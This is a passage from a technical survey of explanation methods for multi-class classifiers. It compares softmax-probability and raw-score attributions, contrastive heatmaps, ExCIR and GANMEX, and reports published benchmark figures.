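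This method corrects the display of a model that is already additive and doesn't explain a black box. An additive model may be less accurate than a black box. On a forest-cover data set, the additive model's balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) was 0.538, compared with 0.938 for boosted trees. On a data set of sensor readings, the two were almost equal, at 0.997 and 0.999.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that LIME's explanations of several classes have the same problem and need the same correction. That would be true of a surrogate that puts its scores through a softmax, as AIM does, but not of LIME's usual linear fits. Those fits estimate probabilities directly, and their coefficients already sum to zero across the classes if every class's fit uses the same copies and features.

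### Comparing a class with its rivals

Heatmaps that explain a neural network's predictions often look much the same for different classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) illustrates this with a picture of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common method, highlights both animals whether the user asks about "zebra" or "elephant". The paper's contrastive version highlights only the animal the user asks about.

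Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, explain why a network chose one class rather than another. They measure how the network would have to change to predict the other class, and use this to weight a heatmap. For "spoonbill rather than flamingo", the map highlights the bird's neck. However, most of the 999 possible comparisons for a photograph of a bull mastiff give the same map, because the dog's face distinguishes it equally well from a golf ball and a minibus. Comparisons between similar classes are more useful. For "bull mastiff rather than boxer", the map highlights the snout.

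A simpler way to include the rivals is to explain a class's probability instead of its raw score, since the softmax combines the raw scores of all the classes. If $\phi^t$ is the gradient of class $t$'s raw score, then the gradient of its probability is

$$p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl(\phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \phi^s\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

The gradient subtracts the competing classes' explanations, weighted in proportion to their probabilities. For "tennis ball" in the original picture, the weights are 0.8 for "golden retriever" and 0.2 for "Labrador".

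Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast in 2022. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their main experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They used bird photographs for which the network's second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept the areas that a heatmap marked as favouring a class, blurred the rest, and then measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability.

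| Class explained | Share in the original photograph | After using the raw-score map | After using the probability map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second choice | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The probability map was clearly better at finding what separates the two classes. Eriksson and colleagues say this is just what one would expect, because the test measures probabilities and the method follows their gradient. They also note that earlier researchers had often backpropagated from the softmax output. When the second choice had a probability below 0.1, the two maps performed almost equally well for the first choice (0.981 for the raw-score map and 0.979 for the probability map).

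All three approaches need access to the network's internals, so they can't explain a black box. But the choice between raw scores and probabilities also matters for methods that use only outputs.

### The case for raw scores

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, recommend raw scores, or well-calibrated class scores, over softmax probabilities. Their method, ExCIR, measures how consistently a feature moves with a class's score over a whole data set:

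$$\text{CIR}_j^{(c)} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sum_i \tilde x_{ij}\,\tilde y_i^{(c)}}{\sum_i \bigl|\tilde x_{ij}\,\tilde y_i^{(c)}\bigr|}\right)$$

Here $\tilde x_{ij}$ is case $i$'s value for feature $j$, and $\tilde y_i^{(c)}$ is its score for class $c$, each measured as the difference from a typical value in the data. The result is 1 if the two differences always have the same sign and 0 if they always have opposite signs.

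They argue that a class's probability depends on the other classes. If a developer added the class "puppy" to the running example's network, the probability of "golden retriever" might fall even if its raw score stayed the same. An explanation of the probability would then change, although the network's evidence for a golden retriever had not.

But raw scores can change without affecting any prediction. Suppose brighter photographs raise the raw scores of all three classes by the same amount. ExCIR could rank brightness as important for every class, although brightness has no effect on the probabilities. A developer studying one output of the network may want to know this, but a user asking why the network chose "tennis ball" needs an explanation that takes the other classes into account.

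ExCIR is quick because it needs only the scores the model has already produced, not altered copies. But it describes a data set rather than one prediction, and it can miss a feature whose high and low values both raise a score. When Sengupta and colleagues kept only each method's eight highest-ranked features, average classification accuracy was 0.622 with ExCIR and between 0.729 and 0.769 with six other methods.

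### Is subtracting two explanations enough?

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, object to answering "why this class and not that one?" by subtracting one class's explanation from the other's. They argue that if roundness explains both "apple" and "orange", as it may because both fruits are round, the difference between the two explanations would be arbitrary. They also point out that the other class's score may stay close to zero on every altered copy. For example, if the black box never gives "volcano" a noticeable probability on any altered copy of the dog picture, subtracting the explanation of "volcano" from that of "tennis ball" just returns the explanation of "tennis ball".

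The point about "volcano" is convincing, but "arbitrary" is too strong for the apple. Subtracting linear surrogates correctly shows how covering a segment changes the gap between two probabilities. However, covering the apple removes its colour and roundness together, so the result can't show that only colour separates it from an orange.

GANMEX therefore compares the picture with a realistic image of the other class that is as similar to it as possible. An image generator, trained using the classifier, produces this comparison image. To explain why a digit was classified as 0 rather than 6, the generator keeps the strokes the two digits share and changes only those that distinguish them. An existing method such as integrated gradients then measures the effect of those changes.

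Shih and colleagues tested this on pictures with objects pasted onto background scenes. The explanation should highlight only the part, object or scene, that differed between two classes. They divided the average importance of the shared area by that of the area that differed, so lower scores are better. Integrated gradients scored 1.59 with a blank comparison image, 0.85 with the nearest training image from the other class and 0.75 with one generated by GANMEX. But when only the scene differed, GANMEX scored 1.03, so it gave the shared object slightly more importance per pixel than the scene. They also report that the quality of the generated images depends on the number of classes and the number of training images per class.

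### Which method suits which question?

| Method | What connects the classes | What it needs | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley compositions | Log-ratios | Outputs and a sample of data | How much did this feature shift the odds between two classes? |
| AIM | A softmax over one table of weights | The top class on many altered training texts | Which words support each class, for thousands of texts? |
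| Corrected additive models | One shared correction per feature | An additive model | How does each class's probability tend to change over a feature's range? |
| Gradients of probabilities | The softmax | The network's internals | Which small areas favour this class over its closest rivals? |
| GANMEX | A comparison image of the other class | The network's gradients and many training images | What would a similar picture of the other class look like? |
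| ExCIR | Nothing, since it scores each class separately | Scores for a whole data set | Which features tend to go with this class? |

A shared tree is poorly suited to answering most of these questions. It could list the segments that support a class, but it would need new queries and a new tree for every picture. It can't show differences within a segment, and it doesn't describe the whole data set.

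The tree is better for questions about combinations of changes. In the photograph that LIMETREE explained, segment 1 could count for or against "tennis ball", depending on which other segments were visible. A method that gives segment 1 a single contribution per class can't show both effects, but a complete tree can show them and also supply counterfactuals, using only the black box's outputs.
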